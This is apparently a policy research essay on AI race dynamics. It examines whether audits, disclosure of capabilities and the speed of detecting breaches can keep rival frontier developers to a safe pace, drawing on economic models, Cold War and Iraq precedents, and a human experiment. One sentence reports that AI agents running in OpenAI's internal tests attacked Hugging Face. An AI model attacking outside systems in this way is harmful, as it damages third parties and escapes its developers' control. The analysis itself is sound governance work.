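- The finding is diagnostic: developers that hold back produce it much more often than cheats do.
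- It moves Holm's belief across the threshold for a decision that Holm actually faces.
- Holm sees the finding, and Tarn knows that Holm has seen it.
- Somebody can act on it in time, for example by resuming training or imposing a penalty.

Tarn faces the same payoffs as Holm, so it will keep holding back only if it thinks Holm is at least 80% likely to do the same. Suppose Tarn passes the strict audit but the report is confidential, and Tarn thinks there is a 70% chance that somebody has briefed Holm. An unbriefed Holm would race, so Tarn can't think Holm is more than 70% likely to hold back, and it resumes racing. If Holm foresees this, even a clean report will not reassure it. The redactions in METR's report on Anthropic create a milder version of this problem, because Anthropic can't easily tell how much of the conclusion its competitors believed.

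### Why auditing safety may not slow the race

The White House Accord tests these conditions because it provides for audits without limiting developers' speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) builds an economic model of competing developers and concludes that the Accord would not slow them down.

Gan's model has three developers. Each chooses what share of its compute to use for making its AI more capable, puts 5% into safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any developer would destroy the value of all three. Otherwise, one developer wins a large commercial prize, and developers that finish earlier are more likely to win it.

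A month's delay gives safety research more time, which at racing speed makes the takeoff safer overall. Gan measures danger as a cumulative hazard H, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). A developer accepts another month of delay only if the month lowers H by at least a certain amount, its *hurdle*. For a racing developer the hurdle is:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three developers, a discount rate of 0.25%, a κ of 7.5% and a prize worth half the industry's value, the hurdle is 8.25% a month.

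Of the 8.25% hurdle, 0.25 percentage points come from ordinary impatience for income and 0.5 points arise because each developer counts only its own losses from a catastrophe. The remaining 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize. If a common rule slowed all three developers equally, their odds of winning wouldn't change and they would count all their losses together, so the hurdle would be 0.25%.

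In the model, three racing developers finish the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all follow the common rule that is best for them jointly, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 6%.

The 18 months is an assumption that Gan took, along with the 75%, from a worked example that the AI Futures Project offered "for the sake of example". Gan then set κ so that racing developers would choose to spend half their compute on capability research, the share at which the research takes 18 months.

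The 69 months is a result that depends heavily on Gan's other assumptions. The common rule cuts capability research to 0.06% of compute, which is nearly a complete stop. Progress continues because Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. Over 69 months it would grow about 2,900-fold, so by the end 0.06% would be more than all the compute a developer had at the start. Gan also assumes that safety knowledge accumulates steadily with time, half of it without any dedicated compute, and that the danger ends with the takeoff period. If the common rule can delay completion by at most 12 months, the takeoff takes 30 months and the chance of catastrophe is 47%. If full-speed development takes 36 months instead of 18, the common rule extends it to 84 months.

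In the model, a racing developer's hurdle doesn't depend on whether an auditor has checked its safety controls. Audits can help only by getting developers to put more effort into safety or by making that effort more productive. If every developer raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, the racing developers would respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe would still fall, from 75% to about 54%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, it would be about 4%.

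The Accord doesn't slow the race in Gan's model, and this follows almost directly from the model's setup. Developers choose their research shares once and never react to what an audit reveals about a competitor, so the model can't show whether a good audit would reassure anyone. But it suggests that reassurance would not be enough, because a developer gains by speeding up even when the others keep to the common pace, as in the prisoner's dilemma. If one developer slows to that pace alone, the other two cut their research only from 50% to 35% of compute, and the industry gets about 27% of the reduction in risk that a common rule would bring. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, firms can respond to each other over time, and they sometimes match a rival's decision to stop.

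The Accord also fails to meet the other conditions. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it names no common auditor and no single method of testing, so nobody can say how often cheating would go undetected. Gan notes that it doesn't require companies to publish audit results and sets no penalties. Writing its four safety measures into law could add penalties but would still leave each developer free to choose its own speed.

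According to Gan's companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), developers don't yet keep the compute records that an audit of speed would need. For example, Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of its research compute went to safety relied on best-effort labels for a single week.

In Gan's model, developers slow to the common pace only if a common rule binds them or they all publish every capability finding immediately. With immediate publication, nobody could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. But foreign rivals could also read the findings, and the model doesn't include those rivals.

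### The missile gap

In 1961 new intelligence about Soviet missiles changed American predictions within months. Americans had begun to fear a "missile gap" in 1957, when the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and then launched the first Sputnik satellites. Kennedy (1958), in *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958*, warned that the most dangerous years would be 1960 to 1964. US intelligence analysts estimated in 1959 that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961.

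According to the National Security Archive, the American reconnaissance satellite programme CORONA began operating in August 1960. By September 1961, the estimate in the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) was only 10 to 25 Soviet launchers. According to an internal CIA history (1975), spies and intercepted communications also helped to close the information gap.

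Analysts' coverage was incomplete, but they would probably have seen a large Soviet ICBM force. They had good coverage of just over half of the areas where the missiles were most likely to be, and they had found five confirmed or possible launch complexes. If each complex had eight launchers, a force of 140 would have needed about 18 complexes. If each of those had an even chance of being in a covered area, analysts would have had only about a 5% chance of finding five or fewer.

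US Air Force intelligence still disagreed. It estimated that the Soviets had about 50 launchers and would have about 250 by mid-1963, compared with 75 to 125 in the main estimate. It argued that the first Soviet missiles had performed so well that Moscow must have deployed them in substantial numbers.

The finding changed predictions because the analysts learned that the Soviet Union could not yet seriously threaten America's nuclear forces with ICBMs. It resolved nothing about Soviet intentions, and the analysts still believed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred launchers as soon as practicable.

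Washington then made sure Moscow knew what it had learned. On October 21, 1961, Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, gave a speech about American nuclear strength, which President Kennedy had approved, according to Time's *Our Real Strength*. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (1986), he recalled that the speech was aimed partly at the Soviet Union and the dispute over access to Berlin. Soviet propaganda had built up an image of great missile strength. After the speech, Soviet leaders could no longer assume that Washington believed it, so threats based on that image were less useful.

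But the discovery did not stop the American build-up. Gilpatric told WGBH that he and Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, had concluded by February or March 1961 that the gap was in America's favour. Yet the United States had 170 ICBMs by the time of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Ingredients of Effective Deterrence*. One reason, according to Time's *The Missile Gap Flap*, is that American planners wanted a force that could survive a surprise attack and strike back, and they couldn't work out how large that force should be from a count of Soviet missiles alone. The finding was enough to change how firmly the United States stood over Berlin, but apparently not how many missiles it built.

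### The inspections in Iraq

United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq on November 27, 2002, to look for banned weapons. By the end of February, the UN commission responsible for chemical and biological weapons and missiles had made more than 550 unannounced inspections at about 350 sites, according to the report reproduced by Scoop. Iraq gave inspectors prompt access in almost all cases.

On March 7, 2003, Mohamed ElBaradei, director of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), told the Security Council that three months of intrusive inspections for nuclear weapons work had found no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, according to the United Nations. Dawn reported that he also said documents supposedly showing Iraqi purchases of uranium from Niger were "not authentic". The inspectors left on March 17, before the US-led invasion. UN News' *IAEA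 should return to Iraq as soon as possible, Security Council told* reports that their nuclear finding had not changed by then.

Every government on the Security Council heard the finding, but the nuclear result was only part of the case against Iraq, and the rest of the evidence was mixed. Hans Blix, who led the other inspections, had reported that Iraq had rebuilt equipment that earlier inspectors had destroyed, and that it could make motors for missiles with ranges well over 150 km. Inspectors had also unearthed eight intact bombs, two of them filled with liquid, according to *Iraq WMD assessments, October 2002 to March 2003*. PBS (2003) reported that Blix told the Council it was hard to interview Iraqi scientists free of official influence. A government could therefore accept ElBaradei's nuclear finding and still believe that Iraq was hiding chemical or biological weapons.

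Failing to find weapons was also weak evidence for anybody who thought Iraq was good at hiding them. Suppose one government was 90% sure that Iraq had hidden weapons, another was 50% sure, and both thought the inspectors had a 60% chance of missing any that existed. After a search that found nothing, the first government should still be about 84% sure and the second about 38% sure. They would then disagree more than before, although both had reasoned correctly from the same evidence.

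The inspectors also ran out of time. In January ElBaradei said he could provide credible assurance about nuclear weapons "within the next few months", according to UN News' *IAEA chief* (2003), and in March Blix also asked for months. Blix presented his programme of remaining work on March 19, as the Acronym Institute's *A Peaceful Path to Disarmament?* (2003) records, two days after the inspectors had left. More time might not have helped, because it is doubtful that Washington would have called off the invasion for any result the inspectors could have delivered.

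In 1961 the government that made the decisions had also gathered the evidence, and it mostly trusted its own intelligence. In 2003 an international body gathered the evidence, and a much more sceptical government decided whether to go to war. A rival reading METR's findings about a competitor is closer to the position of the 2003 government. Rivals could make such findings harder to dismiss by agreeing before an audit which results would count as compliance and how each would respond. A party that wanted to resume racing could still claim that the auditors had not looked hard enough, but resuming would break a specific promise.

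## Does knowing a rival's capabilities make a race more dangerous?

A verified finding about a rival's capabilities can change a developer's behavior in ways that leave everyone worse off. Suppose Holm thinks its rival Tarn is a year ahead, and an auditor tells Holm that the lead is only a few weeks. Holm might skip its remaining safety tests to overtake Tarn, and Tarn, expecting that, might skip its own. Models of technology races give different results on how often such knowledge does harm. The results depend heavily on how likely a developer with a small lead is to win, which nobody has measured for AI.

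### How a narrow lead lowers safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, a disaster hurts every team equally.

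Winning safely is worth 1 to a team and a disaster is worth 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 minus its *enmity*. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The model has three information conditions. Teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, or they know only their own, or they know everybody's.

Suppose both teams' capabilities are public, Tarn leads Holm by 0.2, and enmity is 0.8. If Tarn chooses a safety level of 0.5, Holm can win by choosing a safety level just under 0.3, and winning that way is worth almost 0.3 to Holm. Letting Tarn win is worth only (1 − 0.8) × 0.5 = 0.1 to Holm, so Holm cuts its safety and overtakes Tarn.

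Tarn therefore needs a safety level low enough that overtaking isn't worthwhile. Call Tarn's safety s, its lead Δ and the enmity e. To win, Holm has to go just below s − Δ, so winning is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting Tarn win is worth (1 − e)s. Holm stays behind if:

(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e

Tarn wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2, it chooses 0.25, which leaves a 75% chance of disaster. Holm chooses a safety level of 0.05 and narrowly loses. With a lead of 0.6, Tarn chooses 0.75 and the chance of disaster is 25%. With a lead of 0.8 or more, it takes full precautions. If neither has a lead, neither takes any precautions and disaster is certain.

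### Why more information can raise the risk

When developers know only their own capability, strong ones can take precautions, while weak ones gamble by skipping them. A weak developer wins only if all of them are weak. When capabilities are public, two strong developers will also gamble if their capabilities are close, which happens more often than every developer being weak.

For example, take two developers with an enmity of 0.8 and a maximum capability of 4. Under secrecy, a developer takes full precautions if its capability is at least 1.8, and there is a 20% chance that both fall below that. If capabilities are public, the leader cuts safety whenever the gap between the two is under 0.8, and there is a 36% chance of that.

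The table shows the chance of disaster for the same two developers, calculated with Armstrong and colleagues' formulas. When the maximum capability is low, precautions slow a developer down a lot compared with the differences in capability between developers.

| Maximum capability | They know neither capability | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 63% | 59% |
| 2 | 0% | 27% | 35% |
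| 4 | 0% | 7% | 19% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the danger increases as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row. But in the first row, publishing capabilities lowers the risk for developers that already know their own. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this exception for cases where maximum capability and enmity are both low.

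The last two columns matter most for verification because a frontier developer knows at least roughly what its own models can do. In 2013 it was more reasonable to assume that AI teams didn't know their own capability, because nobody knew how hard the problem was.

The danger of a race also depends on the number of competitors and the size of the market. With five developers and a maximum capability of 2, the chance of disaster is about 60% whether or not they know each other's capabilities. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off.

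Lower enmity makes a close race safer, and developers could lower it by agreeing to share the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the 2013 model a pledge that the winner will donate part of its profits to good causes. Suppose the winner donates half, and developers value the donations at 60% of what the money would be worth to the winner. Effective enmity falls from 0.8 to 0.5, so a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.25. Bova and colleagues find that firms seldom want to withdraw from such a pledge when they learn each other's capabilities, but concede that a winner might become powerful enough to avoid paying.

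### When winning is partly luck

In the 2013 model the highest score always wins, so even a tiny cut in safety can decide the race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, change this assumption for a race between two states. A state's performance is still its capability minus its safety, but better performance only raises its chance of winning:

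chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × performance lead))

Here m is the race's *decisiveness*. When m is zero, each state has an even chance of winning whatever it does. In the limit as m goes to infinity, the better performer always wins and the model becomes the 2013 one.

Suppose Tarn and Holm know that they are exactly level, and Tarn considers cutting its safety s by a small amount, ε. This raises its chance of winning by about mε/4, and winning instead of losing is worth e × s. But Tarn would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster, an average cost of ε/2. Tarn stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

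m × e × s / 4 = 1/2, so s = 2 / (m × e), up to a maximum of 1

The table applies this to an enmity of 0.8.

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance that a performance lead of 0.2 wins | Safety chosen by level rivals | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 73% | 0.5 | 50% |
| 10 | 88% | 0.25 | 75% |
| 20 | 98% | 0.125 | 88% |
| No limit | 100% | 0 | 100% |

Two rivals that know they are level can therefore still be careful, provided that luck plays a large enough part.

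Disclosure has two opposite effects in this model. Rivals compete less if they discover they are far apart in capability, because the laggard has little to gain from taking risks and the leader can take precautions without losing its lead, but they compete harder if they discover they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger when decisiveness (m) is low. In their main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, making capabilities public lowers the risk when m is below 6 and raises it when m is above 6. At m = 6, a developer with a performance lead of 0.2 wins about 77% of the time.

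The harm from disclosure can be small even in a very decisive race. If luck plays no part, the 2013 formulas give a risk of about 49% for this example, with or without disclosure. But with a maximum capability of 4 and an enmity of 0.8, as in the earlier table, disclosure nearly triples the risk.

Decisiveness can also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the US government could forecast fairly accurately how long the work would take. It then spent heavily on speed and, Emery-Xu and colleagues argue, relatively less on safety. Their model therefore supports openness early in a race and secrecy near the end.

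Their historical evidence for the benefits of disclosure is weaker. They suggest that the United States might not have built up its missiles so quickly if the Soviet Union had credibly revealed how few it had. But the build-up continued after Washington learned that it was ahead, and by their own figures the American force had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. They also cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the race. In both cases, the model predicts that a government would slow down after learning it had a large lead, but it did not.

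Another model suggests that a wide gap may not make a race safer. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile waits until it catches up before using a risky technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in an earlier version of that work, a wider gap lowers the risk when hostility is low but raises it when hostility is high. If the high-hostility result applies to the United States and China, proof of a large American lead might make Beijing more willing to take risks.

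### When the loser can also cause a disaster

The 2013 model counts only the winner's precautions. But a trailing developer also trains and runs powerful systems, and it could lose control of one before anybody wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore define overall safety as a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's safety, with the loser's weight at most half.

The race is more dangerous when the chance of disaster depends on both developers' safety instead of only the winner's. If Tarn and Holm are level, with an enmity of 0.8 and a decisiveness of 5, each chooses a safety level of 0.5 when only the winner's safety counts and 0.3 when both count equally, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 70%. When both count, each developer bears all the lost speed from its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit, like a country deciding how far to cut its pollution. Weak developers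 may become more careful, because their safety matters even if they lose, but in the simulations this doesn't make up for the others taking less care.

An average may still understate the danger, because if two systems each have an independent 50% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is 75%. In a plain-language summary of an earlier draft, Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that if developers that lose the race can cause disasters, policymakers should pay more attention to the strongest developers, for example by sharing safety knowledge with the leader.

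### Testing the race on people

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each player ran a company racing against one other company. In every round, a safe choice moved the company forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved it 1.5 steps and also paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player in front won 100 points, worth £2.

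Unsafe choices raised the chance of a setback, which could wipe out the winner's earnings but never the loser's. A winner that had chosen unsafe in every round faced a 10%, 60% or 90% chance, depending on the group. In the 60% group, a winner that had chosen unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% chance.

Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would play more safely with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, and that players' general willingness to gamble would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose the unsafe option about 56% of the time at both risk levels, a negligible difference (Cohen's d of about 0.03). In a group the researchers added later, with a maximum risk of 10%, the figure was 64%, a small to moderate difference from the other two groups (d of 0.32 to 0.34).

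The more interesting results came from unplanned analyses. Among players who had just chosen safe and were in an average race position, the odds of choosing unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen unsafe. That would raise a 50% chance of choosing unsafe to about 66%. But when the researchers accounted for differences between pairs in their general level of risk-taking, the ratio fell to about 1.3 and was no longer statistically significant at the 5% level. Some pairs may have contained two people who liked the unsafe option.

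The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe, each step a player was ahead was associated with about 26% lower odds of that player choosing unsafe. This result was barely significant, and only when the analysis included the player's first-round choice. For players who had just chosen unsafe, the estimates instead showed roughly 20% higher odds of choosing unsafe again for each step ahead.

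The experiment also can't show whether disclosure makes a race safer, because every player could see the rival's progress, choices and accumulated risk. Hiding this information from half the pairs would have tested the question directly. In the experiment, a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas in both models a disaster hurts everyone.

An idealised game can show that competition is enough to make people take risks they might otherwise avoid. It is much weaker evidence of how often companies would do so. A frontier developer has a board, investors and regulators, and its decisions play out over years, while these players were individuals competing for a few pounds. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had AI models play the same game and caution that the game does not fully model a real AI company. Simulated developers are a poor substitute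 for evidence about real ones, because the seven models tested played quite differently from one another, and giving a model the correct arithmetic or changing how it had to answer could alter its choices even though the rules were the same.

### Which model fits today's developers?

To apply either model, an observer has to know how much performance a developer gives up by taking full precautions, because both models measure capability in units of that loss. If full precautions would delay Tarn by ten months and it is two months ahead, its lead is 0.2, and in the 2013 model it would choose a safety level of 0.25. If they would delay it by only two months, the same two-month lead is 1, which is enough for full safety. Testers have measured gaps of several months between American and Chinese models, but observers can infer little about safety from those gaps until somebody estimates this delay.

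An observer could estimate decisiveness, m, by counting how often the developer in front at one stage reached the next stage first. If developers with a lead of 0.2 won about 60% of the time, m would be about 2, and disclosure would probably be safe. If they won 98% of the time, m would be about 20. But there have been few such contests, and public rankings depend partly on when companies release their models. Luck may also matter more or less for the largest prize, a lasting lead over everyone else, than for any single product launch.

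A more direct test is how developers respond when they learn that a rival is close. Suppose Tarn normally tests a model for eight weeks before using it internally, but cuts this to three after learning that Holm has caught up. If its records show that Holm's progress was the reason, and the new model is no less risky than earlier ones, this is good evidence that Tarn sees the race as decisive. If Tarn keeps to eight weeks, luck may matter more, its enmity toward Holm may be low, or a regulator may have required it. An embedded evaluator could check these records, but an outsider usually couldn't.

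In their summary, Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that leading AI companies regularly published their capability results and still invested significantly in safety, contrary to the 2013 model. This is modest evidence for their own version, because the 2013 model also predicts safety spending when leads are wide or enmity is low, and companies have commercial reasons to make their products reliable.

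Decisiveness has probably also risen since they wrote. They expect it to be higher when developers anticipate rapid progress, and METR found that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. A new method could still let a laggard overtake the leader, but their case for openness is weaker for today's frontier developers than for a technology in its early stages.

In both models, each rival makes a single decision. When rivals can respond to each other over time, the speed of monitoring also matters. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms' internal capabilities become visible only after a delay.

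### Revealing safety effort instead

METR avoided inviting comparisons between the four companies in its pilot. Auditors have good reason to be this cautious, because close races are dangerous. Announcing only large gaps in capability wouldn't solve the problem, since rivals would infer from an auditor's silence that the gap was small. Auditors might instead report how much effort each developer puts into safety.

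In the 2013 model with public capabilities, an auditor's report on a rival's safety level would add nothing, because each developer can work out the other's safety level from the capability gap. Real developers can guess wrong. Suppose Tarn leads by 0.2 and enmity is 0.8, so Holm expects Tarn to choose a safety level of 0.25 and chooses 0.05 itself. But Tarn has decided on principle to take full precautions, so Holm wins with a 95% chance of disaster. If an auditor had revealed Tarn's caution, Holm could have won with a safety level just under 0.8, and the chance of disaster would have been about 20%. Tarn would still have lost the race, but it too would have been better off.

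Revealing that a developer is reckless helps less. If Tarn has secretly dropped all precautions, Holm can't overtake it at any safety level, and telling Holm doesn't make Tarn's system safer. Disclosure would help only if somebody could stop or penalise Tarn. In the experiment, players tended to choose the unsafe option more often after a rival had done so, so news of one developer's carelessness might encourage others to copy it.

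Publishing research affects a race differently from publishing a score. In the 2013 model, two developers that know they are equally capable take no precautions, because the slightest cut in safety wins the race. In Gan's model, developers that publish every capability finding immediately are also equally capable, but they slow down. Reporting their safety spending would not slow them down.

Developers could also share safety methods. If a shared method halved the performance that Tarn and Holm lose by taking precautions, Tarn's lead of 0.2 would count as 0.4, and in the 2013 model its safety level would double to 0.5. If they were exactly level, the method would make no difference in that model, because either developer could still win by cutting safety by any amount. With a decisiveness of 5, however, the same method would raise their safety from 0.5 to 1.

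## How quickly must a breach be detected for mutual restraint to hold?

Suppose Tarn and Holm have agreed to hold their development to a safe pace, and Tarn secretly returns to full speed. If Holm finds out the next day, it can speed up too, and Tarn gains almost nothing, but after a year Tarn may have a lead that Holm can't close. The *detection lag* is the time between the breach and Holm's discovery of it. Models in which each rival decides only once can't show how long a lag an agreement can survive, because no rival can respond to a breach. Three economic models from 2026 let rivals respond. The limits they produce depend on numbers that nobody has measured for AI, but in all three, restraint that both sides would have preferred can fail if news of a breach is accurate and late.

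### Pacing along a safety threshold

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a second paper by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that choose how fast to develop, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). The *safety threshold* is the capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle, and it rises at a fixed speed between zero and one. If the stronger firm's capability is above the threshold, a disaster can strike at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. If the firms pause above the threshold, the danger lasts until the threshold catches up. Pacing means developing exactly as fast as the threshold rises, which carries no risk.

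A firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β. In an example with invented values, α is 0.6, β is 0.4, the safety threshold rises at a speed g of 0.5, and the firms discount future profits at a rate r of 0.3. The hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes, is the same in this example at any distance above the threshold.

A racing firm develops 0.5 faster than a pacing one. If Tarn races alone, its profit grows faster by 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If both firms race, each one's profit grows faster by only 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.1, because each firm's progress reduces the other's profit. Whether racing is worth the danger depends on how the hazard compares with these two gains, and the paper's Proposition 4 covers the three possible cases.

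| Hazard | In the example | Can the firms sustain pacing? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.1 | No, however short the lag |
| (b) Between the two limits | 0.1 to 0.3 | Only if the lag is no longer than L* |
| (c) At least (1 − g)α | 0.3 or more | Yes, however long the lag |

In case (a), the danger is so small that both firms would rather race together than pace together. In case (c), it is so large that Tarn wouldn't race even if Holm never responded. Monitoring matters in case (b), where a firm gains by racing alone but not if both race. Tarn then keeps to the agreed pace only because it expects Holm to race once Holm discovers a breach.

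Joint racing is also an equilibrium at every lag, so quick detection makes pacing possible without guaranteeing it.

### The longest lag that pacing can survive

The lag in this model comes from hidden internal progress. A firm deploys each AI model a time L after developing it, and its rival can't see the AI model until then. Each firm paces until it sees something inconsistent with pacing, then races forever.

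If Tarn starts racing today, its faster models reach the market after a time L. Holm sees them and starts racing too, but its own faster models take another L to reach the market. During that second period, Tarn sells products that improve at the racing pace while Holm's still improve at the agreed pace. Tarn also gains a permanent lead of (1 − g)L.

To find the longest lag, compare what Tarn earns by pacing with what it earns by cheating, both as multiples of its profit rate when its faster models first reach the market. Pacing forever is worth:

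P = 1 / (r − g(α − β)) = 1 / (0.3 − 0.1) = 5

With a hazard of 0.20, cheating is worth:

B(L) = 10 × (1 − e^(−0.1L)) + 3.33 × e^(−0.1L)

The part before the plus sign is Tarn's income while Holm's products are still on the agreed pace, and the rest is Tarn's income after that. With a lag of 1, cheating is worth about 4.0, so Tarn keeps to the agreed pace. With a lag of 4, it is worth about 5.5, so Tarn cheats. Cheating and keeping to the pace are worth the same when e^(−0.1L) is 0.75, which gives an L* of about 2.9 time units. If the hazard is 0.25, L* is about 5.5.

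So the more dangerous the technology, the slower detection can be, because a cheat has more to fear from the race it starts. The limit, L*, rises from 0.5 at a hazard of 0.12 to 12.3 at a hazard of 0.29. Faster safety progress also raises it. If the threshold rises at 0.6 instead of 0.5, with the hazard still at 0.20, L* more than doubles to about 6.3. Developers that can't shorten the detection lag could make an agreement sturdier by speeding up safety research.

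It is hard to say whether the lag between real developers is short enough. The forum post *Model access for third parties* guesses that public models will trail the best internal ones by three to six months. That lag is harmless if the example's rates are yearly, which makes L* nearly three years, but too long if they are monthly, which makes L* under three months. In Gan's scenario of an unrestrained race, which has a 75% chance of catastrophe, the hazard averages about 0.35 a month over the last three months, higher than the 0.20 a month in the example's monthly version. A lag that is harmless early in a race could therefore be too long near its end, when everything happens faster.

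The model also assumes that an internal system earns nothing and endangers nobody until its developer deploys it. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's internal tests, so internal systems can do harm. That danger should make secret racing less attractive, while the chance to use a secret system to speed up research should have the opposite effect. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

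Fudenberg and Koh conclude in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. They suggest an embedded evaluator such as METR, which would track research inside the company and so shorten or eliminate the delay in detecting a breach. A firm might want an evaluator out of self-interest, because its rival has less reason to race if the firm can't cheat undetected.

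### When stopping is permanent

In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier model, *Racing to Ruin*, a firm instead learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. Each firm develops at full speed until it stops, and it can never resume. The danger comes only from advancing the frontier, so it disappears once both firms have stopped. Until the news arrives, Holm can't tell whether Tarn has stopped or is still racing.

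If Tarn and Holm each learn instantly what the other is doing, both firms stop by the point where the danger outweighs what a firm would gain by racing on against a rival that had stopped. Tarn can stop there safely because Holm will see it and stop too. If news is slow, Holm's technology keeps improving while Tarn's stands still, and by racing on, Holm can still cause a disaster that ruins them both. If the news is slow enough, Tarn does better by racing on too.

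In an example from Fudenberg and Koh with a hazard of 1, a discount rate of 0.1, an own-capability gain of 0.5 and a rival's effect of 0.25, the critical average delay in receiving news is 15 time units. If the average delay is longer, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, although there are also equilibria in which both stop. If it is shorter, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium. They may still overshoot the safe point because each would like the other to stop first. When monitoring is fast enough, the expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the average delay.

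The lag in *Racing to Ruin* should be easier to shorten than the one in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, because a developer that stops usually wants its rivals to know, while one that cheats wants to hide it. Rivals would still need some way to confirm that an announced stop is real.

### How faster news can destroy an early stop

The critical delay of 15 applies when each firm is sure that the other is rational, meaning that it will stop when stopping is in its interest. Fudenberg and Koh then allow for the possibility that a rival is irrational and never stops. A rational firm might behave the same way if it had huge computing contracts to pay for or if its government forbade it to stop.

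Trust, in this model, is the probability that a firm gives to its rival being rational. The outcome falls into one of three zones:

- With low trust, both firms race forever in every equilibrium.
- With medium trust, rational firms might all stop at once or might all race forever, and both outcomes are equilibria.
- With high trust, stopping first pays if the rival would otherwise be likely to hold out, which limits the chance that two rational firms race forever.

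Faster news changes how much trust each zone requires, and the change can be unhelpful. Suppose Tarn thinks there is only about an 8% chance that Holm is rational. For the same example, the table shows the value of each of Tarn's options as a multiple of Tarn's current profit rate.

| Tarn's option | Average delay of 4 | Average delay of 1 | Average delay of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race forever against a rival that does the same | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
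| Stop on an agreed date, when a rational Holm also stops | 1.51 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| Race past that date and stop only after confirming that Holm has stopped | 1.42 | 1.65 | 1.75 |
| Stop first, when a rational Holm will stop only after hearing of it | 0.86 | 1.07 | 1.20 |

With a delay of 4, an agreed stopping date works. Tarn would do better by stopping on time (1.51) than by waiting for proof that Holm had stopped (1.42), because it would spend too long racing while it waited.

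With a delay of 1, waiting for proof is worth 1.65 to Tarn. If Holm is rational, it reasons the same way, so neither firm stops on the agreed date. Tarn could stop first and hope that Holm follows, but that is worth only 1.07, less than racing. Racing is therefore the only equilibrium once news arrives faster.

With a delay of 0.5, stopping first is worth 1.20, slightly more than racing, so Tarn can stop and let Holm follow when it hears. In this example, stopping on an agreed date fails once the average delay drops below about 2.3, and stopping one after the other starts to work once it drops below about 0.56.

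This clever result is narrow because, with these numbers, the harmful gap appears only if trust is between about 7% and 12%. Below about 5%, no speed of news prevents a race. Above about 12%, stopping in turn becomes possible before stopping together fails. The recovery is also only partial. At a delay of 0.5 and trust of 8%, the model guarantees only that two rational firms have at most about a 90% chance of racing forever. Even instant news lowers that limit only to about 30%.

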